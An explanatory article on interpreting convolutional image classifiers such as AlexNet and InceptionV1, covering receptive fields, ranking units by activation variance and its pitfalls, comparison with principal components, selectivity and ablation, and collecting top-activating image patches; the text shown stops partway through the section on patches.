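# High-variance units in convolutional networks: finding and reading what they respond to at different depths

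## Units, receptive fields and depth in a convolutional network

A convolutional neural network turns an image into an answer, usually a category such as "tabby cat", by passing the image through a stack of layers. Each layer consists of small filters, and a typical network has thousands of them. Training adjusts the numbers in these filters, using a million or more labelled photographs, until the network's answers mostly match the labels. The trained network may classify very well, but the numbers in a filter halfway up the stack bear no obvious relation to anything in a picture.

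One practical way to study such a network is to run many images through it, record how strongly each filter responds, and look at the images that produce the strongest responses. Since there are too many filters to inspect one by one, a researcher can rank a layer's filters by how much their responses vary across the images and start with the highest-ranked, which are the layer's high-variance units. What these units can respond to depends heavily on the layer's depth because of the arithmetic of the layers.

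### What a convolutional layer computes

A digital colour image is a grid of pixels with three numbers at each pixel, for red, green and blue. A filter is a smaller grid of weights, also three numbers deep. To apply it at one place, the network multiplies each weight by the image value under it, then adds up the products and one more learned number, the bias, to get a single number. A filter 5 pixels wide and 5 high has 5 × 5 × 3 = 75 weights, plus the bias (Le and Borji, 2017, *What are the Receptive, Effective Receptive, and Projective Fields of Neurons*). The filter then moves over by a fixed number of pixels, the stride, and the network repeats the calculation with the same weights. This sliding is the convolution, and the width of the filter is its kernel size.

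The network then applies a ReLU (rectified linear unit), which sets every negative value to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. *Neuron Interpretation* (Feucht and Bau, 2024) gives an example with three inputs of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. The weights 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01 give 0.068 − 0.008 + 0.606 = 0.666, which the ReLU leaves unchanged. The weights −3.33, −4.50 and −0.92 give about −3.02, which becomes 0. The example uses an ordinary layer without sliding filters, but a convolutional filter computes the same kind of sum at each position.

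A filter's activation map is the grid of values it produces after the ReLU. A layer with 96 filters produces 96 maps, which together are the input to the next layer, much as the three colour grids were the input to the first. A 5×5 filter over 96 maps therefore has 5 × 5 × 96 = 2,400 weights, which apply to the responses of earlier filters instead of to colours. If one map has high values at vertical edges and another at horizontal edges, a filter in the next layer can respond to corners by adding the two maps' values at neighbouring positions.

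Many layers add further steps after convolution and ReLU. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) describes two optional ones: max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small window of a map, and normalization of responses across maps. Pooling windows usually advance two positions at a time, which roughly halves the map's width and height.

### ImageNet and four networks that recur

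ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs. Most of the literature uses a subset with about 1.3 million training images in 1,000 categories, including many dog breeds. Four networks trained on ImageNet appear often in work on single units.

AlexNet won the 2012 ImageNet competition with an error rate that Zeiler and Fergus give as 16.4%, against 26.1% for the runner-up. It has five convolutional layers, conv1 to conv5, followed by three layers in which every value connects to every value in the layer below. Several slightly different networks are also called AlexNet. VGG-16 is deeper, with thirteen convolutional layers of 3×3 kernels. InceptionV1, which many sources call GoogLeNet, has "mixed" layers that apply kernels of different sizes side by side and stack the resulting maps. ResNet-50 is deeper still and has shortcuts that add a block's input to its output. All four networks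 date from 2012 to 2015 and are no longer current, but they are useful here because their trained weights are public and researchers have already described many of their units.

### One unit, many positions

From here on, a unit means one channel of a convolutional layer, meaning one learned filter applied at every position. For each image, a unit has a map of values, one for each position. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (Yosinski, Clune and colleagues, 2015) displays AlexNet's conv5 layer as 256 small greyscale pictures of 13 by 13 values. Each picture is one unit's map for the input image, and a bright patch on the left of the map means a strong response on the left of the image.

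Many sources use "neuron", but with different meanings. Feucht and Bau note that some researchers mean the whole filter, while others call the filter a channel and reserve "neuron" for a single position in its map. *Feature Visualization* (Chris Olah and colleagues, 2017) uses the second meaning. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) uses "neuron", "cell", "unit" and "feature" interchangeably. A claim about "most neurons" in AlexNet is therefore ambiguous. Based on the layer sizes listed in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2014), its five convolutional layers have 96 + 256 + 384 + 384 + 256 = 1,376 units, but the total is 650,080 if each layer's units are multiplied by the number of positions in its maps.

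### How much of the image can reach a unit

The receptive field of a unit at one position is the region of the input image that can affect its value there. *Do Convnets Learn Correspondence?* (Long, Zhang and Darrell, 2014) defines it as the set of input pixels with a path through the network to that value. The architecture alone determines the receptive field, so training does not change it. All units in an ordinary convolutional layer have receptive fields of the same size.

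Le and Borji give the rule for computing that size layer by layer, starting from a single pixel:

new size = old size + (kernel size − 1) × accumulated stride

The accumulated stride is the product of the strides of all the layers below. A kernel of width 3 covers two more neighbours than a kernel of width 1, and each neighbour is one step away on the grid beneath. If the layers below have strides of 4 and 2, one step on that grid corresponds to 8 pixels in the image. Pooling layers are treated the same way, with the pooling window as the kernel. The ReLU works on one value at a time, so it has a kernel size of 1 and does not enlarge the receptive field.

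According to *AlexNet and Learned Image Representations*, AlexNet's five convolutional layers have kernels 11, 5, 3, 3 and 3 pixels wide. The first layer has a stride of 4, and 3×3 pooling with a stride of 2 follows the first, second and fifth convolutions.

| Layer | Kernel | Stride | Accumulated stride below | Receptive field, in pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 11 | 4 | 1 | 1 + 10 × 1 = 11 |
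| pool1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 11 + 2 × 4 = 19 |
| conv2 | 5 | 1 | 8 | 19 + 4 × 8 = 51 |
| pool2 | 3 | 2 | 8 | 51 + 2 × 8 = 67 |
| conv3 | 3 | 1 | 16 | 67 + 2 × 16 = 99 |
| conv4 | 3 | 1 | 16 | 99 + 2 × 16 = 131 |
| conv5 | 3 | 1 | 16 | 131 + 2 × 16 = 163 |
| pool5 | 3 | 2 | 16 | 163 + 2 × 16 = 195 |

Long and colleagues report the same sizes for the convolutional layers, but *Visualizing and Comparing Convolutional Neural Networks* (2014) lists 47, 87, 119 and 151 for conv2 to conv5. The rule gives these sizes if the pooling windows are 2×2 instead of 3×3.

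These numbers put a hard ceiling on what an early unit can detect. Take two photographs that agree inside one 11×11 square and differ everywhere else. At the position belonging to that square, every conv1 unit has exactly the same value for both photographs, because nothing outside the square enters the sum. An AlexNet input is 227 pixels wide, so the square holds 121 of 51,529 pixels, or about a quarter of one percent. No conv1 unit can tell a dog's face that fills half the picture from a patch of brown carpet with the same few pixels in it. (A very distant face might fit inside the square. But a conv1 unit has just one weighted sum with which to pick it out, and that is very little to recognise a face with.)

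A large receptive field allows a unit to respond to a whole object but does not require it to. *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation* (2013) shows this with pool5 units in an AlexNet-type network, whose receptive fields cover 195 of the 227 pixels in each direction. One of these units responds to dog faces and also to arrays of dots. Another responds to red blobs, which can be detected from a much smaller area. The paper also notes that only units at central positions have the full field, because near the border part of the square falls outside the image.

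Zhou and colleagues measured how much of a unit's theoretical receptive field affects its response. For each unit, they took the images with the strongest responses and covered each image with a small 11×11 patch, moving it in steps of 3 pixels to make about 5,000 altered copies per image. A spot counted as part of the unit's field if covering it changed the response substantially. They then aligned the resulting maps on the position of the strongest response and averaged them. In the AlexNet they had trained to recognise scenes, the average measured width was 17.8 pixels at pool1 (theoretical width 19), 37.4 at pool2 (67) and 72 at pool5 (195). The measured field still grows with depth, but far more slowly than the theoretical one.

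Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, explain that pixels near the centre of a unit's receptive field have more paths to the unit than pixels at the edge, and so carry more weight. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that the pixels' influence has a Gaussian shape, highest in the middle, and occupies only a fraction of the theoretical field. They call this smaller region the effective receptive field. Le and Borji use the same phrase for the full theoretical region in the image, and keep "receptive field" for a unit's connections to the layer directly beneath. Anyone comparing numbers between papers therefore needs to check which region each number describes.

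### Early, middle and late

Layer count is a poor way to compare depth between networks. The receptive field of the third convolutional layer is 99 pixels wide in AlexNet but only 10 in VGG-16. By the last pooling layer, the two networks have similar receptive fields, at 195 and 212 pixels. Araujo and colleagues give 483 pixels for ResNet-50, more than twice the width of its usual input. In networks with parallel paths, such as ResNet-50 and InceptionV1, the path with the largest receptive field determines the overall size, provided that the paths' receptive fields have the same centres.

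For InceptionV1, "early" will mean the layers conv2d0 to conv2d2, "middle" mixed3a to mixed4a, and "late" mixed4b to mixed5b. The first boundary is where plain convolutions change to mixed layers. The second is a convenience, since the type of layer does not change there, but receptive field sizes give some reason for it. InceptionV1 starts with a 7×7 kernel at stride 2, pools at stride 2 between its blocks, and has kernels up to 5×5 in its mixed layers. Along the widest path, the calculated receptive fields are 7, 11 and 19 pixels wide for the three early layers, and 59, 91 and 171 for the middle ones. At mixed4b the width is 235 pixels, which exceeds the 224-pixel input. So an early unit depends on a small fragment of the image, a middle unit on anything from a modest patch to most of the image, and a late unit, at least near the centre, can in principle depend on nearly all of it.

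### Activation space and directions

A layer with 256 units produces 256 numbers at every position, and the next layer works on all of them together. *Feature Visualization*, by Olah and colleagues, describes each set of 256 numbers as a point in activation space, which has one axis per unit.

The activations of two units can be plotted on a plane. The horizontal axis shows the activation of unit A, the vertical axis shows that of unit B, and each dot is one position in one image. Because the ReLU outputs no negative values, all the dots lie in the upper right quarter or on its borders. A dot far to the right and close to the horizontal axis marks a position where A responded strongly and B hardly at all. An arrow from the origin is a direction, and it represents a weighted combination of units. For instance, the arrow (0.6, 0.8) represents 0.6 × A + 0.8 × B, and a dot at (3, 4) has the value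 1.8 + 3.2 = 5 along it. The arrow (1, 0) represents unit A alone, so a single unit is also a direction, one that lies along an axis.

Now suppose that A and B tend to rise and fall together, so the dots form a cloud stretched along the diagonal. If each unit has a variance (average squared distance from the mean) of 1 and their correlation is 0.8, the variance is 1.8 along the diagonal and 0.2 at right angles to it. The total is still 2. These two directions are the principal components of the cloud. The first is the direction of greatest variance, and the second is the direction of greatest variance among those perpendicular to the first. In a real layer, the process continues until there are as many components as units. Principal components depend on the correlations between units, which are not used when ranking units by variance, so the two methods can pick out quite different things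 in the same layer.

A layer can have no more mutually perpendicular directions than it has units. It may still store more features than units by letting the features' directions overlap, which researchers call superposition.

### Where the idea comes from

Neuroscientists characterised cells by what excites them before convolutional networks existed. In the 1950s, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel showed a cat images on a screen while recording from its primary visual cortex. As Nguyen and colleagues recount, one cell fired strongly for a bar of light, but only at certain positions and orientations. Hubel and Wiesel's work also suggested that the visual system detects local features first and progressively combines them into more complex patterns, an idea that convolutional network researchers have borrowed freely.

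In 2009, Dumitru Erhan and colleagues started from an arbitrary input and altered it step by step so that a chosen unit responded more strongly, a technique now called activation maximization. According to Feucht and Bau, early units in a network for handwritten digits yielded lines and curves, and late units yielded whole digits.

In 2013, Zeiler and Fergus collected the nine strongest responses over ImageNet's validation photographs for a sample of units at each depth. Their pictures of AlexNet's first layer showed filters for very fine and very coarse detail with little in between, so they reduced the kernel from 11 to 7 pixels and the stride from 4 to 2, and classification improved. Two years later, Yosinski and colleagues released software that shows every map in a network live while a person moves objects in front of a webcam. One conv5 unit in their AlexNet responded to the faces of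 humans, a cat and a lion, although ImageNet has no category for faces.

In 2017, Olah and colleagues published *Feature Visualization* with several thousand activation-maximization images, covering all the channels of InceptionV1. The network itself has no obvious order in which to look at them.

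## Ranking units by variance, and what the ranking captures

A researcher can rank the units of a layer by their variance, which can be computed from a single run over a set of unlabeled photographs.

### The recipe

To rank the units in a layer, we first run a large set of images through the network up to that layer. For each image, we pick one position at random and record the value of every unit there. In AlexNet's conv5, each image contributes 256 numbers, or one point in activation space. With 100,000 images, this gives a table of 100,000 rows and 256 columns, where each column holds the values of one unit.

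Then compute the variance of each column. A convenient formula is:

variance = mean of the squares − square of the mean

A unit with the values 0, 0, 1, 0 and 4 on five images has a mean of 1 and a mean square of 3.4, so its variance is 2.4. The ranking sorts the units from the largest variance to the smallest and keeps the top k.

The choice of k depends mostly on how much time is available for inspecting units. In *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks*, Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2020) estimate that interpreting one direction in InceptionV1 takes about two minutes. At that rate, AlexNet's 1,376 convolutional units would take 46 hours, and the top 20 in each of its five convolutional layers would take a little over three. Units should be ranked within each layer, because typical activations differ in size from layer to layer and a pooled list could consist almost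 entirely of one layer's units.

A unit can carry information about the image only if its activation varies, which is why units are ranked by variance rather than, say, by mean. A unit that takes the value 50 at every position of every image has a very high mean and zero variance. Someone could delete it and adjust the biases of the next layer without changing the network's output.

The highest-variance units also best approximate the layer's activations in one exact sense. If k units are kept and the rest are fixed at their means, the average squared distance between the true activation vector and the altered one is the sum of the fixed units' variances, so keeping the k units with the highest variance minimizes this error. But the resulting error in the network's output may be quite different. The ranking also ignores duplication. Two units that always have the same value get the same rank,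 although reading the second adds nothing to reading the first.

### Position and the ReLU

The recipe leaves several choices open, and they can change the order of the units.

The position sampled from each image is usually random. Google Research's *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* describes a map of InceptionV1's activations built from a million images with one random position each, and Dey and colleagues did the same in 2020. They argued that using the central position would bias the collection towards what photographers tend to put in the middle. For example, a unit that responds to sky might hardly vary there. They also left out the outermost ring of positions, which leaves 121 of the 169 positions in conv5's 13 × 13 grid. Convolutional layers usually fill the area beyond the image with zeros, so a unit near the border responds partly to an edge that is not in the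 photograph.

Taking one position per image saves storage, which matters if the researcher wants to keep the vectors for later use. Computing the variances alone requires only two running totals per unit, one of the values and one of their squares, so all the positions can be included. The extra positions add little new information for their number, because neighbouring positions have nearly the same input. In conv5, neighbouring receptive fields are 163 pixels wide and offset by only 16 pixels.

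Recording the highest value in each unit's map, rather than the value at a random position, can reverse the ranking. Suppose 10% of pictures contain a dog, and in those pictures a dog-face unit reaches 10 at four of the 169 positions in its map and is zero everywhere else. A random position has a nonzero value in about 0.24% of samples, so the unit's variance is about 0.24. A texture unit that has the value 3 across its whole map in 5% of pictures, and is otherwise zero, has a variance of 0.43 and ranks higher. With the highest value in each map, the texture unit's variance stays at 0.43 but the dog-face unit's rises to 9. Sampling random positions therefore gives a higher rank to units that respond over large areas. This matters most in late layers, where units that respond to small, local objects are of particular interest.

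The next choice is whether to record values before or after the ReLU. The next layer receives only the ReLU's output, so variation below zero has no effect on it. A unit that alternates between −10 and −2 has a variance of 16 before the ReLU and 0 after it. Less extreme cases are common, because the bias alone can move a unit's values into or out of the negative range, which the ReLU sets to zero. For example, three units with normally distributed values, a standard deviation of 1 and means of 2, 0 and −2 all have a variance of 1 before the ReLU, but variances of 0.96, 0.34 and 0.006 after it.

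Values after the ReLU are better for choosing which units to examine, because the network uses those values. Values before the ReLU may be better for fitting principal components, because the ReLU puts a large share of the points at exactly zero, and a straight direction describes the resulting distribution poorly. Studies have used both, so a published ranking is hard to reproduce without knowing which values it is based on.

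### Two units with the same variance

Suppose one unit fires at 10 on 1% of inputs and is at zero on the rest. Its mean is 0.1 and its mean square is 1, so its variance is 1 − 0.01 = 0.99. Another unit fires at 2 on half of all inputs and is at zero on the rest. Its mean is 1 and its mean square is 2, so its variance is 2 − 1 = 1.00. The two would rank next to each other, even though the first is highly selective and might respond to something as specific as a bicycle wheel, while the second only splits the inputs into two halves.

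For any unit that is either off or firing at a fixed height, the variance is

height² × p × (1 − p)

where p is the share of inputs on which it fires. To reach a variance of 1, a unit that fires on half the inputs needs a height of 2, one that fires on 10% needs 3.3, one that fires on 1% needs 10, and one that fires on 0.1% needs about 32. Rare units can make the list, but only with very strong responses. The same formula explains why a unit that responds to several unrelated things may rank high: with three unrelated triggers, each present in 1% of inputs, the rare unit's variance would rise from 0.99 to 2.91.

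Other statistics separate the two units easily. The simplest is the share of inputs on which a unit fires. Another is kurtosis, the average fourth power of the distance from the mean, divided by the square of the variance, which is 98 for the rare unit and 1 for the common one. A researcher who already has the table of activations can compute either with almost no extra work, so it makes sense to check how each unit's variance arises when ranking by variance.

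The rare unit also needs many more images than the common one for a reliable variance estimate. In a sample of 1,000, it fires about 10 times, but 7 or 13 would not be unusual, and would give a measured variance of 0.70 or 1.28. The common unit's measured variance stays close to 1.00, so the rare unit could land well above or below it by chance. With a million images, the rare unit fires about 10,000 times, give or take 100, and the uncertainty in its variance falls to about 1%. Dey and colleagues used a million images in 2020 and thought that far fewer would probably do. That is plausible for finding the main directions of a layer, which was their purpose, but ranking rarely firing units exactly takes more images. An easy check is to split the images into two halves, rank the units on each half separately, and count how many of the top k appear in both lists.

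A unit's variance depends on the image set as well as the unit, so the ranking changes when the set does. On a set of dog photographs, however large, a unit that distinguishes cars from lorries would stay near zero and fall to the bottom of the ranking.

The strongest responses of a high-variance unit may not explain its variance, because real units are seldom just on or off. Suppose a unit fires at 10 on 0.1% of inputs, at 2 on 20%, and at 0 on the rest. Its mean square is 0.1 + 0.8 = 0.9 and its mean is 0.41, so its variance is 0.9 − 0.41² ≈ 0.73. Most of this comes from the moderate responses. But the top patches would all come from the 0.1%, so someone studying them would see inputs that had little to do with the unit's place in the ranking.

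In a related objection, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) note that most methods for explaining units cover only a unit's very highest activations, and argue from experiments that these are not enough to account for its effect on the network. Ranking by variance takes moderate activations into account, but interpreting a unit from its top patches leaves them out.

### Why a large variance need not mean an important unit

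The scale of a ReLU unit is largely arbitrary. If we multiply all of a unit's incoming weights and its bias by 3, the sum at each position triples, and so does the value after the ReLU, because tripling a number does not change its sign. If we then divide the next layer's weights on this unit by 3, that layer computes the same sums as before, and the network's output stays the same for every image. The unit's variance, however, is nine times as large, because its values have tripled.

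The same rescaling works with any positive factor. A factor of 100 multiplies the variance by 10,000, so a large enough factor could move any unit with nonzero variance to the top of its layer's ranking without changing what the network does. Max pooling preserves this equivalence because multiplying all the values by a positive factor multiplies their maximum by the same factor. The equivalence is exact throughout VGG-16, which has no normalization, but not for the first two layers of the original AlexNet, where responses are normalized across maps.

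A unit's raw variance can change while the network's function stays exactly the same, so it cannot measure the unit's contribution to that function.

The freedom to rescale units is less of a problem when variance is only used to choose where to look first, because training partly determines the scales. Most ImageNet networks were trained with weight decay, which penalizes the sum of the squared weights. Suppose a unit's squared incoming weights add up to A and its squared outgoing weights to B. Multiplying the incoming weights by c and dividing the outgoing weights by c changes the total to c²A + B/c², which is smallest when the two terms are equal. Weight decay therefore pushes each unit towards a particular scale among the equivalent ones. Training may not come close to that balance, and even perfect balance would not make variance a measure of importance.

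Multiplying each unit's variance by the sum of its squared outgoing weights removes the arbitrary scale. If rescaling a unit makes its variance nine times larger, its squared outgoing weights become nine times smaller, and the product stays the same. The product measures how much the unit's variation moves the sums in the next layer, so a unit with a variance of only 0.01 can matter a good deal if the next layer multiplies its output by 100. The product doesn't account for what later layers do with those sums, which may depend on the other units.

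### What batch normalization changes

Many networks from 2015 onwards apply batch normalization between the convolution and the ReLU. It subtracts a unit's mean and divides by its standard deviation, both computed during training over all positions in the current batch of images. It then multiplies the result by one learned number, usually written γ, and adds another, β. After training, the network uses averages of the means and standard deviations stored during training.

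Dividing by the standard deviation removes the effect of the incoming weights' scale, because tripling those weights also triples the standard deviation and leaves the normalized value unchanged. But γ and β can still change the unit's scale. Tripling both and dividing the outgoing weights by 3 raises the unit's variance ninefold without changing the network's outputs.

Immediately after batch normalization, and before the ReLU, each unit has a variance of about γ² on images like those in the training set. Ranking units by variance at that point is therefore the same as ranking them by the size of γ, which can be read from the stored weights without running any images. After the ReLU, the variance also depends on β. If the values were roughly normal to begin with, batch normalization with γ = 1 and β = 2, 0 and −2 would produce the three bell curves centred on 2, 0 and −2, whose variances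 after the ReLU ranged from 0.96 down to 0.006.

The original AlexNet and VGG-16 have no batch normalization, and neither does the InceptionV1 in which Olah and colleagues visualized every channel. PyTorch's version of that network, GoogLeNet, does have it, so a ranking from one version may not carry over to the other. ResNet-50 has batch normalization after every convolution, but each block then adds its input to the result without normalizing the sum. The variance of a channel at the end of a block may therefore have accumulated over several blocks, and γ alone no longer predicts the ranking.

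### High-variance units against principal components in AlexNet

In *Neuron-based explanations of neural networks sacrifice completeness and interpretability* (2025), Dey, Taylor and colleagues compared how well high-variance units and directions that combine several units summarize a layer in AlexNet. They wanted explanations to be complete, meaning they accurately reflect the network's function, and interpretable, meaning people can understand them. A layer's equation would be a perfectly complete explanation, but nobody could learn much from reading it.

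They sampled much as described above, taking one activation vector at random from each ImageNet image and recording values before the ReLU. They then represented these vectors using two sets of axes, the units themselves and the principal components, and sorted the axes in each set by variance.

To show what an axis represents, they placed evenly spaced points along it, from the lowest observed value to the highest. For each point they found the image patch, the size of the layer's receptive field, whose activation vector was closest to it. Placed in a row, the patches show how the input changes along the axis. In 2020 Dey and colleagues had instead synthesised an image for each point by optimisation, and had reached only the first two layers of InceptionV1. In *Studying CNN representations through activation dimensionality reduction and visualization*, Dey (2021) calls the newer display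 simple and greatly improved, and says it made every layer of AlexNet accessible.

They did not use activation maximization because it makes the effect of a single axis hard to isolate. An optimiser that increases one unit's activation can also change all the others, whereas a patch close to a given point in activation space has to match it on every unit.

But requiring closeness on every unit has a drawback, which is probably greater for units than for principal components. In a layer of 256 units, each with a variance of 1, a typical activation vector is about 16 away from the mean. Two points that lie two standard deviations to either side of the mean on one unit's axis are only 4 apart. The other 255 units dominate the distance from each point to the patches, so the same patch may well be nearest to both. A principal component with a fifth of the layer's total variance has a standard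 deviation of about 7, so the corresponding points are about 29 apart and their nearest patches are much more likely to differ. The display may therefore make units look less coherent than they are, though this would be less of a problem for a unit whose highest values lie many standard deviations from its mean.

For completeness, Dey and colleagues used two measurements. One is the cumulative explained variance ratio:

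share explained by the top k axes = (sum of the variances along the top k) ÷ (sum of the variances along all axes)

For the correlated pair of units in section 1, one unit explains 1 ÷ 2 = 50% of the variance, and the first principal component explains 1.8 ÷ 2 = 90%.

Explaining 80% of the variance in fc1, the first of AlexNet's three fully connected layers, takes the 2,782 highest-variance units, or 68% of the layer's 4,096. The first 42 principal components, about 1% of the total, explain the same share.

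The first k principal components of a sample always explain at least as much of its variance as any other k perpendicular directions, including any k single units. The comparison is therefore informative only for the size of the gap, which is very large in fc1.

If all 4,096 units in fc1 had the same variance, it would take 3,277 of them to reach 80% of the layer's variance. Sorting by variance reduces this to 2,782, only 15% fewer. So fc1 has no small group of dominant units, and the top 20 account for a tiny part of its variance. These numbers don't necessarily carry over to the convolutional layers, which have at most 384 units and apply each of them at many positions. However, Dey and colleagues found the same general pattern across AlexNet's layers, with variance far more concentrated in the leading principal components than in the leading units.

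Principal components also depend on the arbitrary scale of each unit. Tripling the activation of unit A in the correlated pair and dividing its outgoing weights by 3 leaves the network's outputs unchanged, but it turns the first component from (0.71, 0.71) to about (0.96, 0.27), almost entirely along A. The count of 42 therefore describes fc1 at the scales that training gave its units.

The other measurement of completeness is closer to what the network does. Dey and colleagues removed axes from a layer one after another, in descending and in ascending order of variance, and recorded how far accuracy fell on ImageNet's validation images. Removing a direction, rather than a single unit, means subtracting the part of each activation vector that lies along it, which changes many units slightly. In most layers of AlexNet, removing the highest-variance principal components reduced accuracy more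 than removing the same number of highest-variance units.

This is expected if variance is related to function, since a given number of leading components always contains at least as much variance as the same number of units. It does not show that removing components does more damage than removing units when the amount of variance removed is the same. A fair test of that would compare removing 42 components in fc1 with removing 2,782 units. But Dey and colleagues were asking a more practical question: what should a person look at if they have time to study only k things? An equal count is the right comparison for that.

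Twenty-two people took part in a study of interpretability. Each participant saw two versions of the display for the same axis, one with the patches in their proper order and one with them shuffled, and had to pick the one that changed coherently from left to right. Guessing would be right half the time. In every layer, participants did better on average with principal components than with units, and the difference was largest in conv2, fc1 and fc2.

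The task is sensible, because someone who cannot tell the true order from a random one has not understood what changes along the axis. Passing it is weaker evidence of understanding, because a person can see that a row of patches gets steadily brighter without knowing what the network uses the direction for. The task also favors gradual change, so a clear unit could do badly on it. For example, a unit that is inactive until a dog's face appears would give a row of miscellaneous patches with dogs at one end. Together with the likely disadvantage of units in the display, this makes the user study the least secure part of the comparison, much less secure than the result on explained variance.

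Dey and colleagues conclude that methods for explaining networks like AlexNet should avoid using units as their basis and instead use one that accounts for representations spread over many units, such as principal components. Their case against units is better supported than their advice on what to use instead. In their own 2020 study, they built an artificial layer of 28 Gabor filters, which respond to stripes, and varied only the spacing of the stripes, their angle, and the order of dark and light. Principal component analysis recovered the spacing and the order but missed the angle, with either three or six components. Independent component analysis, which looks for statistically independent directions and does not require them to be perpendicular, recovered all three properties.

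*On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) points out that principal components are built to minimise reconstruction error, which does not make them meaningful, and calls their poor interpretability a major bottleneck. A survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), adds that much of the information of interest depends on context and that variance alone cannot capture it. It also reports that in recent benchmarks principal components did worse than most alternatives, including sparse autoencoders, at detecting concepts and steering a network's output. These objections also apply to high-variance units, because they concern the use of variance as a guide and not just principal components.

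Variance seems to be related to the order in which networks learn. *Learning dynamics reveal the natural basis of visual representation*, a conference abstract, follows the units and principal components of ResNet-50 networks throughout training on ImageNet. The higher-variance components were almost fully developed early on, before the lower-variance ones. The low-variance components that appear later may be just as necessary for telling similar categories apart.

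### Other ways to choose units

Drawing units at random is the alternative that takes the least work. It doesn't prioritise any units, but it is the only method that supports a claim about the layer as a whole. If 15 of 20 randomly drawn units respond to textures, the layer's share of texture units is probably between 55% and 95%. The same count among the top 20 units by variance wouldn't support an estimate of that share, because textures cover large areas and the ranking favours units that respond over large areas. A top-variance list shows which units account for most of the layer's variation on one set of images, at the scale that training happened to give them.

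Choosing units at random also reduces accuracy less than one would expect from the fc1 figures. In the last layer before the output, a large enough random subset of units can support classification about as well as the same number of leading principal components. This is evidence against the idea that explained variance measures usefulness. The likely reason is that the same information is present in many overlapping groups of units, so most sufficiently large groups contain it.

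A third approach is to look for class selectivity, the degree to which a unit responds to one category more than to the rest. The usual index is

(highest category mean − mean over the other categories) ÷ (sum of the two)

with a unit's values averaged over its map first. It runs from 0, for equal responses to all categories, to 1, for responses to a single one. Unlike variance, it separates the two constructed units. Suppose the rare unit fires on every image of 10 of ImageNet's 1,000 categories. Its highest category mean is 10, its mean over the other 999 categories is 0.09, and its selectivity is 0.98. If the common unit fires on half the images in every category, its selectivity is 0. Tripling a unit's scale triples both means, so the index does not change.

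Class selectivity, however, requires labels and measures only differences between the labelled classes. An edge detector in conv1 responds to every category and scores near zero, though it is among the easiest units to understand. The face unit that Yosinski and colleagues found in conv5 would also score lower than its clear preference for faces would suggest.

Ablation experiments undermined the once widespread assumption among researchers that selective units were the ones that mattered. Google DeepMind (2018) summarised work in which its researchers removed units from image classifiers and measured the damage. They concluded that "cat neurons" may be more interpretable but are not more important. They also found that networks which generalise well rely much less on single directions than networks which have memorised their training images. The choice of replacement value matters in such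 tests. Fixing a unit at its mean did more damage than fixing it at zero, even though the mean is the better substitute by squared distance, which is another sign that error within a layer is a poor guide to error in the network's answer.

Networks can largely learn without class selectivity. Showing this requires penalizing selectivity during training, because removing units from a finished network doesn't test how it could have learned. With such a penalty, a small ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten categories, keeps its accuracy while the average selectivity of its units falls by a factor of about 2.5. Cutting selectivity by a factor of about 20, almost to zero, changes accuracy by only 2%. On a reduced version of ImageNet, less selectivity can even raise accuracy by more than 2%.

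The parts of a layer that carry readable information about a category also differ from the parts that the network depends on to recognise it. In AlexNet, VGG-16 and two newer convolutional networks, the region of activation space whose removal selectively harms performance overlaps only partly with the region from which a simple linear classifier works well. These results date from about 2018 to the early 2020s and concern networks that were modest even then, but they apply directly to high-variance units, which come from the same kinds of network.

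Another way to rank units is by how much damage ablating each one does. This has the advantage of measuring an effect on the output, and rescaling a unit does not change the result. But it takes far more computation than variance, because every unit needs its own run over the test images. For AlexNet's 1,376 convolutional units and the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, that is about 69 million passes through the network, while variance needs one pass per image. Ablation can also rank important units too low when they are redundant. If two units carry the same information, removing either one may do little harm, so both end up near the bottom of the list even if removing both would be disastrous.

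| Way of choosing | Runs over the images | Labels | Affected by rescaling a unit | Units it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance | One | No | Yes | Rare or very local detectors, units with a small scale |
| Random draw | None | No | No | No particular kind |
| Class selectivity | One | Yes | No | Units useful to many categories |
| Ablation effect | One per unit | Yes | No | Units with a duplicate |

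A reasonable plan is to use variance to draw up a first list and then ablate only the units on it. Twenty units drawn at random from the rest of the layer make a useful comparison, especially if the person interpreting the units doesn't know which list each came from, because someone who expects high-variance units to be meaningful can easily see meaning in them.

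## Finding the inputs that drive a unit most strongly

A unit's rank does not show what it responds to. To find out, researchers look for the inputs that activate it most, either by searching photographs for the patches with the highest activations or by constructing an image through activation maximization. The two methods tend to mislead in different ways, so it helps to use both.

### Top patches from real images

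To collect the top patches of a unit in AlexNet's conv5, you run each photograph through the network up to that layer and record the highest of the 169 values in the unit's map, along with its position. You then keep the nine photographs with the highest values. One pass over the images is enough for all 256 units, because you can keep a separate running list of nine for each unit.

The next step is to crop each photograph to the receptive field at the recorded position. With AlexNet's usual padding, the receptive field at the middle of the map covers pixels 33 to 195 of the 227 in each direction. At a corner, 64 of the field's 163 rows and 64 of its 163 columns fall outside the photograph, which leaves a crop of 99 by 99 pixels.

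Each photograph should contribute only one patch, because otherwise all nine patches could show the same dog. Neighbouring receptive fields overlap almost completely, so a unit that responds strongly to a dog at one position will probably respond almost as strongly at the next.

Some studies, such as *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023), score a photograph by the average of the unit's map instead of its highest value. The two scores can favour different photographs. Suppose a dog-face unit has the value 10 at four positions for a portrait of one dog, and the value 6 at 24 positions for a picture of twelve small dogs. The portrait has the higher maximum, but the picture of twelve has the higher average (0.85 against 0.24). The maximum is the better choice for a unit that detects something small, and it also provides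 the position for the crop.

It can be hard to tell which part of a top patch a unit responds to. In their 2019 survey, Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a unit whose strongest image is a bird on a branch. The unit might respond to the bird or to the branch, and more patches help only if some show one without the other. Zimmermann and colleagues similarly note that the top patches for a feather detector will be full of birds, so they will also show beaks, claws and blue sky.

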